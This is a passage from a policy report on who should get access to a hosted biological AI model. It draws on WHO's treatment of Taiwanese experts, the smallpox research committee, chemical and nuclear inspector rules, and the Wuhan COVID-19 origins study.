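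Taiwan's invitations had to be renewed every year, so China could keep Taiwan out without expelling it. The invitations stopped even though Taiwan's scientists had become no less competent and no more dangerous. If access to a hosted model depended on a similar political understanding, a researcher could lose her account because her country had elected a different president.

### What the two resolutions settle

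Both sides appeal to the same two resolutions. In 1971 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 2758, which recognised the representatives of the People's Republic as China's only legitimate representatives to the UN and expelled those of Chiang Kai-shek, who led the Republic of China from Taiwan. The World Health Assembly did the same at WHO in 1972, in resolution 25.1.

Beijing holds that Taiwan is part of China and that the resolutions settled who represents China. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the 79th WHA’s Rejection of the Proposal* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, concludes that Taiwan has no right to attend the Assembly without the central government's approval. Taiwan's supporters answer that the resolutions decided only who sits in China's seat. As Oilouch told the Assembly in May, neither resolution mentions Taiwan, determines its status or authorises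 another government to represent its people.

Talmon makes a careful legal case for a conclusion close to Beijing's. He accepts that an observer need not be a state. But Articles 18(h) and 71 of WHO's Constitution require a government's consent before WHO invites a national organisation from its country, and he argues that consent must be required, with even more reason, before it invites part of a state's territory. He also notes that China consented to the 2009–2016 arrangement.

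This argument depends on Taiwan being part of China, which is the point in dispute and which neither resolution states. Talmon relies on UN and WHO practice to support that claim. The large majorities against Taiwan are evidence of this practice, but Taiwan's supporters have the better reading of the resolutions' text. That reading has helped them little at WHO. Gian Luca Burci, formerly WHO's chief legal counsel, told Health Policy Watch that the secretariat has to follow the UN's position that Taiwan is not a separate state. He added that WHO is probably the only UN organisation to have any contact with Taiwan.

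Other populations have been in a similar position. Until the early 1970s WHO had no representatives from mainland China, because it recognised the government in Taipei. West Germany worked for more than 20 years to keep East Germany out. Talmon lists Kosovo, Northern Cyprus and Abkhazia among the places that now lack membership or observer status in international organisations because their statehood is disputed. A rule written with Taiwan in mind could therefore also affect applicants from these places.

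Both resolutions concern who represents China, and the consent rules that Talmon cites concern organisations, so they don't make clear whether an individual Taiwanese scientist could use a research tool. WHO's dealings with individual Taiwanese experts are a better guide.

### The 2005 memorandum on Taiwanese experts

Until 2005, Taiwanese health officials irregularly attended some WHO technical meetings as advisers. On 14 May 2005, WHO's secretariat and China signed a memorandum of understanding about such contacts. Neither side had published it by 2014, according to Herington and Lee. China Daily reported that Taiwan's foreign ministry was still calling it confidential in May 2020.

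Soon after the signing, Chinese officials described the contents to Chang Jung-kung, a Kuomintang spokesman. By that account, as reported in the Taipei Times (2005), WHO could invite Taiwanese experts individually, and they could, if necessary, say that they came from "Taiwan, China". WHO could also send staff to the island to study diseases and help in an emergency. China's health minister publicly described the contents in much the same way (China Daily, 2006).

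These accounts leave out the memorandum's restrictions, which makes it sound fairly generous. Herington and Lee, drawing on WHO records, report that Taiwanese officials could take part only in a personal capacity and only after China's health ministry had approved them. WHO also agreed not to invite Taiwanese officials of director-general rank or above. According to a Lancet article by McKee, quoted in the Taipei Times (2006), WHO had to have contacts cleared by the Chinese delegation in Geneva at least five weeks before a meeting, and the Chinese authorities had a say in which Taiwanese individuals took part.

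Attending in a personal capacity usually protects experts from government interference. Under the memorandum, it prevented Taiwanese experts from representing their own government, while another government decided whether they could attend. An AI host that promised to treat every applicant as an individual could still give member states this control over access if it consulted them in private.

Observer status did not remove these controls. In September 2010, when Taiwan was attending the Assembly as "Chinese Taipei", senior WHO officials sent staff an internal memo, which a Taiwanese lawmaker released the following May. The officials instructed staff to call the island the "Taiwan Province of China", list information about it under China, and avoid implying that its institutions had a separate status (Taipei Times, 2011). Technical units also had to route communications with Taiwan's contact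 point through a designated WHO contact, according to a later Taipei Times report (2011). Taiwan's health minister formally protested at the 2011 Assembly.

### How many experts get in

The available figures measure different things:

| Period | Whose figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2008 | Herington and Lee | Taiwanese representatives attended 21 of roughly 1,000 WHO technical meetings |
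| 2011 | Herington and Lee | Of 21 meetings and activities Taiwan applied to join, WHO approved eight, rejected nine and did not answer on four |
| 2009–2019 | Taiwan's government | WHO invited Taiwan to 57 of the 187 technical meetings it applied to attend |
| Year to May 2026 | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Beijing approved applications from 18 Taiwanese experts |

The first figure is not a refusal rate, because Taiwan would not have applied for every meeting. The third is a success rate of about 30% over 11 years, and Taiwan was an observer for eight of them. Beijing's figure counts people instead of meetings, and without the number of applications, China could have approved nearly everyone or hardly anyone. The figure does show that Beijing still considers these approvals its decision.

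WHO describes its cooperation with Taiwan more favourably than Taiwan does. WHO's *Information sharing on COVID-19* (2020) lists a Taiwanese contact point with access to a password-protected site for outbreak information, and two Taiwanese experts who took part in a research forum that February. Tang and Kao's *WHO counters Taiwan ad saying it is isolated from world health body* reports other examples, including a Taiwanese expert on WHO's roster for the International Health Regulations. The Taipei Times (2020) reported the reply of Taiwan's health minister, who said that Taiwanese experts were rarely invited to the related meetings and that WHO had never let Taiwan into its laboratory networks. A later minister told Health Policy Watch, in *Taiwan Excluded as World Health Assembly Opening Focuses on Pandemic Preparedness*, that Taiwan could not supply data to WHO's global influenza surveillance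 system. These accounts are mostly compatible. WHO gives Taiwan information and lets some of its experts take part, but Taiwan has much less access to the shared laboratory work, which is what a hosted biological model would most resemble.

China and Taiwan disagreed about how Taiwan's experts were able to join the February 2020 forum online. China's foreign ministry said Beijing had approved their participation. A Taiwanese spokeswoman replied that China was claiming credit it didn't deserve, the South China Morning Post reported. Because the approval process is confidential, outsiders cannot tell who was right. A researcher given access to a hosted model through a similar process might not know which government had approved her, or which could later withdraw its approval.

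The damage done by exclusion is harder to judge. During the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, Taiwan could not notify WHO through normal channels, and political obstacles delayed or blocked assistance. Yet Herington and Lee's interviewees thought that Taiwan had coped relatively well and that WHO's expertise was useful but not essential. Exclusion from an AI model would likewise matter most if researchers had no comparable tool.

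### When a Taiwanese affiliate is enough

China has also cited Taiwan to exclude an organisation based in another country. The Wikimedia Foundation, the American non-profit that runs Wikipedia, sought observer status at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and copyright. WIPO's members normally admit observers by consensus. In September 2020 China objected, citing material on Wikimedia sites that it said violated the one-China principle, as well as Wikimedia Taiwan, an independent volunteer group affiliated with the Foundation.

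China was the only country to object in 2020, and the United States was among those that supported the application. China objected again in 2021 and 2022. All three attempts ended without consensus, so the Foundation did not get observer status. China had a large majority behind it at the World Health Assembly, but it did not need one to block the application at WIPO.

If member states had to approve each institution that uses a model, a university outside Taiwan that runs a joint laboratory with a Taiwanese institute could face the same objection. It might then have to choose between keeping its Taiwanese partner and getting access for its other researchers.

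### Where a virologist's application could fail

Suppose a virologist at a public university in Taipei applies to use a WHO-hosted model to predict which mutations would let a bird flu virus escape a vaccine. Her project is sound and her laboratory is safe.

A Taiwanese researcher's application could fail if every applicant needs the endorsement of a member state's health ministry. Taiwan is not a member, so its ministry could not provide one. China's ministry could, and WHO's past practice suggests that staff might ask Beijing for it. Taiwan's government opposed WHO's memorandum with China, so the researcher might have to choose between using the model and following her government's policy. Even if she accepted Beijing's role, five weeks' notice would be a serious delay during an outbreak. Applying as an individual would avoid this obstacle only if no applicant needed a government's endorsement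 and staff did not seek one informally.

Next, the host has to check where she works. Carter and Butchello's managed-access framework requires a link to a legitimate institution or group and, for some uses, evidence of scientific work or institutional oversight. If WHO kept a list of trusted institutions, staff following the 2010 memo might leave her university off it or list it as Chinese. She could offer publications and a video interview in her own name, but these do not show that her laboratory has a working biosafety committee. An independent scientific body could inspect the laboratory and vouch for it. Applying through a colleague at a foreign university might also work, unless member states could object to that university's links with Taiwan.

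An applicant from Taiwan cannot submit the form without completing the country field, even if she applies as an individual. The standard international list of country codes calls the island "Taiwan, Province of China", so a programmer could reproduce Beijing's preferred wording without any instruction from WHO. She could select that option, as experts did when they attended meetings as coming from "Taiwan, China", but some applicants would refuse. The host could instead ask for the laboratory's city and address, which would tell it more about where the work takes place. It would still need to accept her passport, issued in the name of the Republic of China, as proof of identity without treating this as recognition of a state.

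Finally, someone has to sign an agreement on how the virologist may use the model and handle its results. WHO might hesitate to sign with a Taiwanese public university, since staff could see this as recognising a separate public institution. Signing with a private body would probably be easier. Tang and Kao report that Adimmune, a Taiwanese vaccine manufacturer, contributes to WHO's framework for sharing influenza viruses and vaccines. The virologist could sign for herself, which may be enough if she only sends queries and receives answers. But she cannot commit the university to securing its computers or investigating misuse, and she may have no right to upload virus sequences that belong to the university or a hospital. WHO might also list any data she contributed under China, even if it had agreed to treat her as an individual.

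A route for individual applicants would therefore work best if the host's published rules let staff verify identity, laboratory safety and purpose without asking any government, and let independent bodies supply the evidence that an unrecognised government cannot. The Assembly might accept such rules more readily than an invitation to Taiwan, because members would not have to vote on the island's status. China could still press the staff in private, and they could leave the application unanswered, as WHO did with four of Taiwan's 21 requests in 2011. If staff had to decide by a fixed deadline and give written reasons, the virologist could at least challenge a refusal.

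## Smallpox virus: research approved by a WHO committee

WHO has limited dealings with Taiwan's scientists, but for more than 25 years it has reviewed American and Russian research on variola, the virus that causes smallpox. The disease killed up to 30% of those who caught it, according to WHO, which declared it eradicated in 1980. Only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, may still hold the live virus, and both need WHO's approval to experiment with it. This is one of the closest existing arrangements to an international panel that decides who may use a hazardous biological AI model.

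### Two repositories and one committee

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) keeps its collection in Atlanta. Russia's is at VECTOR, a state virology institute near Novosibirsk in Siberia. In 2021 CDC held 360 distinct virus samples and VECTOR held 120 strains, according to the WHO (2022) report on that year's review meeting.

In 1999 the World Health Assembly put off a plan to destroy both collections and, in the same resolution, called for experts to advise on which research still needed live virus. WHO set up the Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research that year. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the committee oversees all work with live virus, safety inspections of the two laboratories, the sequencing of viral genomes, and the distribution of viral DNA to other researchers.

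WHO's current membership list names a chair and 16 other scientists, from 12 countries including China, Pakistan, Brazil and Israel. Three work at or have retired from US institutions, and none comes from a Russian institution. CDC and VECTOR each have a representative as well.

Members serve in a personal capacity, but many work for governments. The chair works at a British defence laboratory, and in 2021 seven people on the committee, including the two representatives, declared that they worked for government agencies. Some may find it hard to ignore what their employers want.

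WHO made the two representatives' seats permanent in 2021, so the only two organisations that apply to use the virus sit alongside the people who judge their applications. Reserving seats on an AI model's access panel for its two heaviest users would look odd. But WHO's arrangement lets the United States and Russia each see what the other is doing with the virus, which may be part of why both accept it.

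### How a mouse study won approval

Doctors can no longer test smallpox drugs on patients, so researchers need an animal that falls ill from the virus. The US CDC, for example, proposed using "humanized" mice, which carry transplanted human cells or tissue. WHO approved part of the project in 2019 and gave a further approval in 2020.

At the committee's meeting in November 2021, Christina Hutson of the CDC reported the results so far. Her team had infected mice with variola and given some of them tecovirimat, an approved smallpox drug, for 14 days. All the untreated mice died. The drug was fully effective only when treatment began on the day of infection. When treatment began later, half the mice died.

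Hutson asked to extend the study in one of two ways. CDC could repeat the experiment in mice with a more complete human immune system, or give the original kind of mouse the drug for 21 days. Committee members generally liked both options, and one suggestion was that CDC consider studying which human cells let the virus spread. After the meeting, CDC filed a written request to amend the project. Seven committee members voted for it and none against, and WHO approved it in December.

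The committee assesses projects and makes recommendations, but WHO's staff approve the projects, according to *Smallpox eradication* (2019), a report by WHO's Director-General. The voting table in the 2021 report has columns for yes votes, no votes and the majority opinion, which suggests that a lone dissenter cannot block a project. The table does not name the seven who voted on the mouse study, so readers cannot tell whether VECTOR's representative voted on an American proposal or whether CDC's representative voted on CDC's own.

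After a project is approved, the laboratory reports on it every year, and the committee advises whether it should continue. CDC told the 2021 meeting that it had used variola virus 28 times that year, 25 of them to develop antibody treatments. VECTOR had used live virus in only one study and planned to resume the others in 2022, once WHO approved their continuation. The committee's reports go to the World Health Assembly, so every member government can see what the two laboratories have been doing.

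A hosted AI model's request logs would be much fuller than these records, but the committee's procedure would still be a reasonable way to review long projects, because it lets reviewers approve part of a proposal, wait for results, and then approve more.

### Many approvals and no recorded refusals

In 2018 the committee assessed ten ongoing projects, and WHO approved them. In 2021 the committee endorsed continuing all twelve existing projects, seven at CDC and five at VECTOR, and also endorsed the amendment to the mouse study. No refusal appears in either year's report.

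Several things could explain this. Most decisions concern renewals of work the committee already knows. Even in 2013–2014, according to WHO, all the live-virus proposals that a scientific subcommittee approved were requests to extend existing projects. The laboratories can also find out what the committee will accept before submitting a proposal, as CDC did with its mice. And WHO can approve part of a project instead of rejecting all of it, as it did in 2019.

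The committee may also be reluctant to refuse colleagues. It has twice formally advised that developing vaccines or diagnostic tests no longer requires live virus. In 2021 members again urged the two laboratories to find ways to develop diagnostic tests without it, yet half of the twelve projects they endorsed at that meeting concerned vaccines or diagnostics. The laboratories replied that they used live virus only for the last stage of testing, after working with related viruses. That is a serious defence, since a smallpox test never tried on the real virus might fail in an outbreak. Still, the committee has been stricter in its general advice than in its decisions on individual projects.

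WHO's firmest limits are rules that bind both laboratories. Its current rules prohibit any genetic engineering of variola, although in 2004 the committee voted to let researchers insert a gene for a fluorescent marker into the virus. The marker would have made drug screening 10 to 100 times faster. Geoffrey Smith, then the committee's chair, described the vote to Walgate in *Gene manipulation for variola?*, but neither he nor WHO would say who had made the proposal. Miller reported in *7 recommendations on smallpox* that the recommendation still needed WHO's approval.

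A ban that applies to every country is easier for rivals to accept than a refusal aimed at one of them. An AI host could likewise block certain requests for all users, such as requests for changes that would make a virus spread more easily. It would then have to decide less often whether to trust a particular country's scientists with the answer.

### Who may hold viral DNA

WHO's rules allow other laboratories to work with pieces of variola's DNA. They set four main limits:

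- Only CDC and VECTOR may hold more than 20% of the genome.
- Nobody may try to produce live virus from DNA.
- Nobody may genetically engineer the virus.
- Research with live virus must take place in the maximum-containment laboratory at CDC or VECTOR, with WHO's prior permission.

This is a form of tiered access. A researcher elsewhere can use a fragment to develop a diagnostic test without getting the means to rebuild the virus. However, WHO issues the rules as recommendations, so they depend on national governments to write them into their own laws or safety guidelines.

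WHO has been able to confirm compliance when a country cooperates. In January 2014, WHO safety staff and a member of the committee watched the destruction of South Africa's remaining cloned fragments of variola DNA. Five months later, someone happened to find 16 old vials at a US facility outside the authorised repository. CDC tested them and found live variola virus in six. WHO staff watched their destruction too, but the virus had been outside the repository for decades without WHO knowing.

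Digital information is even harder to contain. The committee has asked CDC and VECTOR to publish the genome sequences of all their available samples, partly to help researchers find drug-resistant strains. It has also discussed how easily laboratories can now turn a sequence into a virus. In February 2020, a Swiss laboratory rebuilt the COVID-19 virus about a week after receiving synthetic DNA fragments, before Switzerland had reported its first case. Researchers had already made horsepox, a relative of variola, from scratch. WHO restricts access to the physical virus but encourages publication of the sequences, which an AI developer would use to train a model.

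### A destruction date that never arrives

WHO's decisions on individual projects have gone smoothly, but the political question of whether the virus should exist has been open for more than three decades. WHO first planned to destroy the stocks in 1993, according to Grant's *WHO punts on smallpox*. Its members have repeatedly postponed the decision since then.

| Year | What the World Health Assembly decided |
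|---|---|
| 1996 | To destroy the stocks in June 1999 |
| 1999 | To keep them until 2002 at the latest, while research continued |
| 2002 | To keep them longer, with no new date |
| 2007 | To hold a major review of the research in 2010 |
| 2011 | To destroy them eventually, once members agreed on a date |
| 2016 | To discuss the matter again in 2019 |
| 2024 | To keep them, with another review by 2029 |

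The dispute was most open in May 2011, when the United States and Russia proposed that members wait five years before even discussing a date for destroying the virus. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the European Union, Canada, Israel, Colombia and China were among those in favour. About 20 countries objected strongly, including Iran, Malaysia, Thailand and Zimbabwe. A Malaysian diplomat said there was no longer a scientific reason to keep the virus, and Russia's envoy answered that destruction could not be undone.

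A working group then looked for a compromise. The Assembly reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed, as the objectors wanted, but also that members had to agree on a date by consensus, and only when crucial research was finished. Either of the two states that held the virus, the United States and Russia, could therefore prevent a date from being set by withholding agreement. The virus would stay where it was until a date was set, so they could keep it without persuading the other members.

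They also carried out the research that was supposed to determine when the virus would no longer be needed. In 2018 most of the committee thought live virus was still necessary for developing antiviral drugs, and stressed the need for a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat. US regulators approved one, brincidofovir, in June 2021. That November, the committee said the research programme was meeting its objectives, but it did not conclude that the work could stop. It now advises WHO to keep the virus to prepare for smallpox and to help fight mpox, a related disease.

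The mpox argument is a serious one, though it could look like an excuse to keep the stocks indefinitely, and the People's Health Movement has repeatedly called for their destruction. WHO's *Progress reports* (2025) counts 124,753 confirmed mpox cases in 128 countries from 2022 to 2024, and governments have used smallpox vaccines and drugs against the disease. Destroying the stocks would also offer less protection than it would have in 1993, because laboratories are increasingly able to make viruses from published sequences.

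WHO's rules would have allowed a vote on destroying the virus, but a vote might not have changed the outcome. The United States and Russia, which hold the virus, had wide support in 2011 and could well have won. Even if they had lost, the virus would have been destroyed only if they did it themselves, because WHO has no means of taking it from them. Similarly, if a government kept its own copy of an AI model's weights and the other members voted to shut the model down, they would have to rely on that government to delete its copy.

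### Inspections in Atlanta and Siberia

Since 2007 the World Health Assembly has required WHO to inspect both repositories every two years. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* explains that independent experts usually inspect a laboratory after it has shut down and decontaminated for annual maintenance, because they can then enter areas that are difficult to reach while staff are handling live virus. WHO publishes the inspection reports with sensitive details removed.

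The latest inspection of CDC ran from 27 April to 1 May 2026, three months after the United States left WHO. According to WHO (2026), the inspectors found nothing that required immediate correction and described sustained compliance with international standards. They also identified areas for improvement and asked CDC for a follow-up plan. WHO last inspected VECTOR from 3 to 8 November 2025.

The United States let an international team inspect one of its most sensitive laboratories even though it had given up its vote in the Assembly that ordered the inspections. It probably did so partly because refusing would have given Russia grounds to close VECTOR to inspectors as well. CDC also benefits from being able to show other countries that its stock is safe. An AI host might likewise keep some cooperation from a state that had left it, if the state still wanted something in return, such as access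 for its scientists or information about a rival's use of the model.

One visit with mild findings doesn't show that the US government would obey an unwelcome instruction from WHO, or that CDC still asks for permission before each new project. The latest meeting report on the committee's page dates from November 2024, when the United States was still a member of WHO. However, the committee's membership list still includes a CDC representative.

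The inspections have also been less frequent than the two-year rule requires. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists a visit to VECTOR in early 2019 and no other until October 2023, a gap of four years and eight months. The pandemic accounts for some of this gap. WHO moved one planned visit from December 2021 to 2022 because too few inspectors were available, but the list shows no visit to VECTOR in 2022. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 may have added to the delay. The longest gap between inspections of CDC in the same period was three years.

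Publication can also be slow. The report on CDC's May 2022 inspection has a 2024 WHO reference number, which suggests that it took well over a year to appear. An outside government relying on these reports would have learned about a problem long after the inspectors did. A user of a hosted model can send thousands of requests in a day, so audits at this pace would help check the host's security but would be far too slow to catch misuse.

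### Why a hosted model would be harder to govern

The committee reviews a dozen or so projects a year from two laboratories, CDC and VECTOR, and has never had to decide whether to admit a large and varied group of researchers. Outside scientists can gain access to the virus only by working with one of these laboratories. For example, Vanderbilt University in Tennessee and the American company BioFactura sent antibodies to CDC for testing, and chemists in Novosibirsk, Samara and Moscow supplied compounds to VECTOR. An Iranian or Taiwanese virologist would first have to persuade CDC or VECTOR to run her experiment. If both declined, WHO would receive no application and so could not record a refusal.

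The two applicants also depend on each other's restraint. If experts close to Washington tried to block VECTOR's projects for political reasons, Russia could push to block CDC's. The committee continued to review both countries' work after the invasion of Ukraine, and in November 2024 it recommended that both keep developing antiviral drugs. This is encouraging evidence that scientists can keep making joint decisions while their governments are in open conflict. But the United States and Russia both want to keep the virus and have a similar amount to lose. A researcher from a small country with no laboratory would have no comparable way to discourage objections.

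Smallpox virus is also easier to monitor than an AI model because staff can count the vials and record when anyone moves them. When one of CDC's freezers failed in April 2021, CDC moved the samples to another and notified WHO in writing. If someone copied an AI model's weights, the original would still be on the server, so nothing would appear to be missing.

The largest difference is that WHO cannot enforce a refusal, whereas a body that ran an AI model on its own server could do so by not opening an account. If WHO refused to approve a project at VECTOR, the virus would still be in VECTOR's freezer. WHO could report a breach to its members, but it could not stop the experiment. This may be another reason why refusals are so hard to find, since a committee that cannot enforce its decisions has an incentive to negotiate changes instead. Because the AI body could enforce its refusals, governments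 would have more to gain from controlling its reviewers than they have had at WHO, and its reviews might be less calm than the smallpox committee's.

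## Inspectors and investigators refused by states

WHO can inspect the smallpox laboratories only because the American and Russian governments let foreign experts in. Under the treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons, inspectors visit many more countries, and a government can reject an inspector by name without showing that the person has done anything wrong. WHO had no such treaty when it sent scientists to Wuhan in 2021 to study the origins of COVID-19, and it had to agree the list of scientists with China.

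### Chemical inspectors: accepted unless a state objects

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons, and its Technical Secretariat in The Hague sends inspectors to military sites and chemical plants. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out how a person becomes an inspector. The Secretariat sends every member state the names, nationalities, ranks and qualifications of the people it proposes. Each state must acknowledge the list immediately and then has 30 days to reject anyone on it in writing, with or without giving a reason. Anyone it does not reject in that time counts as accepted.

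A state that rejects an inspector bars that person only from its own territory and other places under its control. The Secretariat can propose someone else for that state.

Governments may also object to an inspector they have already accepted, but the objection takes effect 30 days after the Secretariat receives it, so they may still have to admit that inspector in the meantime. Once the Secretariat has notified a state of an inspection, that state may not try to remove anyone on the team. The notice includes the inspectors' names, so without these limits a government could wait to see who was coming and then object to the person most likely to find something.

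A state must issue each inspector a visa within 30 days, so it cannot lawfully accept an inspector and then keep her out by delaying her visa. The visa must allow repeated entry and last at least two years.

A state may reject any number of people, provided it accepts enough inspectors for the Secretariat to rotate them. If the Director-General thinks that rejections are hampering the work, he must refer the matter to the Executive Council. The Council consists of member governments, so its response to a political refusal is also a political decision.

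A small weakness of the procedure is that the 30 days start only when the state acknowledges the list, and the requirement to do so "immediately" sets no fixed date. A government that never acknowledged the list could claim that the 30 days had not started. An AI host that borrowed this procedure would do better to count from the day it sent the names.

### Nuclear inspectors and the need for consent

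The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and research reactors to weapons. It must designate inspectors for each country they visit, which means formally assigning them there after the government has had a chance to refuse. Iran accepted the basic rules in the 1970s, in an agreement reproduced in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974). A later model protocol, which countries can add to such agreements, changed what happens when a government does not respond to a proposed inspector. The IAEA's *Report to the Board of Governors by the Committee* (1997) contains the draft.

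| Question | Chemical Weapons Convention | Iran's 1974 agreement | 1997 model protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| What if the state does not answer? | The inspector counts as accepted after 30 days | The agency cannot designate the inspector, although Iran is supposed to answer within 30 days | The inspector counts as accepted after three months |
| Can the state object later? | Yes, with 30 days' delay, but not to a team already announced | Yes, at any time | Yes, at any time |
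| How soon must it issue a visa? | Within 30 days | As quickly as possible | Within one month |

The model protocol also counts a notice as received seven days after the agency sends it by registered mail, even if the state does not acknowledge it.

Iran applied the protocol provisionally from January 2016 to February 2021, so the older consent rule was in force when the dispute over inspectors arose in 2023. The newer rule would have made little difference, because Iran had already accepted the inspectors it then removed, and both texts allow a government to withdraw its acceptance.

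### Iran's withdrawals in 2023 and 2025

On 16 September 2023 Iran told Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, that it was withdrawing the designation of several inspectors. They were among the agency's leading experts on uranium enrichment, which can produce material for a bomb, and had worked at Iran's enrichment plants. Iran had removed another inspector shortly before. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, said that Iran had now removed about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors assigned to it. He conceded that Iran's agreement with the agency formally permitted this, but condemned it as "disproportionate and unprecedented".

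Iran's explanation was mainly about foreign governments, not the inspectors. Its foreign ministry called the withdrawal retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). *US, E3 misused IAEA to achieve own political objectives* (2023), from the Iranian outlet Press TV, reported that the ministry's spokesman, Nasser Kanani, said these governments had misused the agency for their own ends. Press reports citing diplomats said French and German nationals were among those removed, which would mean that Iran punished individual experts for their governments' actions.

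The four governments protested three days later in the *Joint Statement on Iran’s De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors* (2023), published by the German Federal Foreign Office. Another group of states complained to the agency's Board of Governors that Iran was also denying visas to agency officials, according to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement*. In November, Grossi still called the loss of the inspectors a "very serious blow", according to Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023). The Board can act when repeated refusals impede inspections, but it took no such action at its meeting that month, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*.

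Two years later, the IAEA still had 122 inspectors designated for Iran, according to its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). With that many available, the agency can always send someone else, which makes it harder to show that a refusal has impeded inspections. But an inspector who has spent years at an enrichment plant may notice a change that a newcomer would miss. A rule that protects only the number of inspectors therefore lets a government remove the best ones. An access panel for an AI model could lose its only specialist in a dangerous virus family in the same way.

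Iran removed another two experienced inspectors in August 2025, this time over their conduct. At the end of a visit to the Fordow enrichment plant on 14 May, the inspectors kept some pages of a document describing the site and took them to Vienna. The IAEA returned the pages on 26 May and said it regretted the oversight. Iran called the inspectors' actions a breach of the safeguards agreement. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) calls the removal unjustified, because the pages held nothing that compromised the plant's security and the inspectors had not breached confidentiality.

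In this case, outsiders can at least follow the argument. Taking the papers was a mistake, and an AI model's host would want to know if one of its auditors had done something similar. An independent person could have decided whether the mistake justified the loss of both inspectors, but the agreement left that decision to Iran.

By then the withdrawals hardly mattered. Israel and the United States had attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency had pulled out its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran had passed a law suspending cooperation. A procedure for naming inspectors can't help once a government refuses to let any of them in. The agency has since had access to the Bushehr power plant, most recently in September 2026, but not to the other key sites. The Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council that same month, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog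 urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

### The team that went to Wuhan

In May 2020 the World Health Assembly asked WHO's Director-General to help identify the animal source of the COVID-19 virus and how it reached humans. That July, WHO and China agreed on terms for a study in which Chinese researchers would start the work and an international team would review it with them. WHO invited experts from several countries, but the terms required China and WHO to agree on the team's final membership.

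The resulting group had 17 international members and 17 Chinese ones. Vanity Fair reported in 2021 that the US government had proposed three experts and WHO had accepted none. The member from an American institution was Peter Daszak, whose organisation, EcoHealth Alliance, had funded research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Critics saw a conflict of interest, since a leak from that institute was one possible explanation for the pandemic. China may have rejected the three US nominees, or WHO may have preferred other people. WHO's staff may also have left out names they expected China to refuse, in which case China would have kept those people out without objecting to anyone.

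After the names were agreed, the team still needed China's permission to enter. In early January 2021, some members had already set off when it emerged that China had not finalised this permission, and Tedros, the Director-General, said publicly that he was very disappointed. The team arrived on 14 January, spent two weeks in quarantine and had about two more weeks for its visits.

The WHO team asked for the individual records of 174 people known to have had COVID-19 in Wuhan in December 2019. Such records can show whether early patients had visited the same places or met the same people. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member of the team, said afterwards that it had received only a summary. Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese side, answered that Chinese law prevented the visitors from taking away or photographing some of the data, but that both sides had looked at it together in Wuhan.

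Both accounts could be partly true, because seeing a database on someone else's screen is different from having time to analyse it. This is a familiar problem with secure research environments. An AI host might also refuse to let its logs leave the building, in which case its reviewers would need to be able to run their own searches on the full logs instead of watching the operator run a few.

The joint report, published in March 2021, called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". Tedros said the same day that team members had described difficulty getting raw data, and that the laboratory hypothesis needed further investigation. In July, WHO proposed a second phase that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and China rejected the plan.

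### WHO's own advisory group

WHO then set up a standing committee, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). WHO no longer needed China's agreement on the members. It appointed 27 people from applicants to an open call, and they serve in a personal capacity.

In its June 2025 report on COVID-19, SAGO concluded that most of the available evidence pointed to the virus having spread from animals to people, but that it could neither properly investigate nor rule out a laboratory leak. WHO had asked China for hundreds of virus sequences from early patients, more detail about the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. China had not supplied them. SAGO's chair, Marietjie Venter, said that one member had resigned shortly before publication and three had asked WHO to take their names off the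 report.

China had set out its position in a government white paper two months earlier and has not changed it since. It says that it shared its information with WHO openly, that the 2021 study dealt with the question of a laboratory origin, and that investigators should now look at the United States. WHO's members cannot compel China to hand over more information.

WHO had more freedom in choosing SAGO than in choosing the Wuhan team, but SAGO was no better able to obtain records held in China. Independent reviewers of a hosted model would have an advantage because the host would hold the record of every request. The reviewers could check for themselves whether a user in Wuhan had asked the model for a more transmissible virus, but they would still need the Chinese government's help to learn whether anyone had made the virus in a laboratory.

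### Objections to reviewers, auditors and users

A government that cannot stop a researcher from applying may try to remove the people who judge her application or check her work, much as the United States blocked appointments at the WTO. The case for letting a government reject an auditor is strongest when the auditor has to visit its laboratories. Suppose the host wants to inspect an institute in Isfahan after one of its researchers sends the model several worrying requests. Iran could refuse the auditor a visa, and the host would have to offer someone else. But the host could also suspend the institute's access until Iran accepted an auditor, a quicker and more direct form of pressure than the IAEA has.

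A reviewer who reads the same researcher's requests at the host's headquarters never enters Iran, so Iran could remove her only if a rule allowed it. If the members insisted on such a rule, they could adopt a useful limit from the chemical convention and bar governments from objecting to a reviewer after she had been assigned to a case. A government with evidence of bias could still take it to an independent person with the power to replace her.

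Both the chemical and the nuclear rules require the organisation to tell governments each inspector's nationality. In the 1990s American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government, so states have some reason to worry about spies among inspectors. But nationality is poor evidence about any one person, and a government that can object without giving reasons never has to produce better evidence. A host could leave nationality off the summaries it sends to members and accept only objections about a person's conduct, institution or project. Names and employers would often reveal nationality anyway, so requiring governments to give reasons would probably matter more than leaving nationality out.

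Treating silence as acceptance would also help applicants, because a government could no longer keep a researcher waiting for years by failing to reply. But if one objection could still keep an applicant out, the rule would only let successful applicants in sooner. Just as many would fail as under ordinary consensus, which already counts silence as assent.

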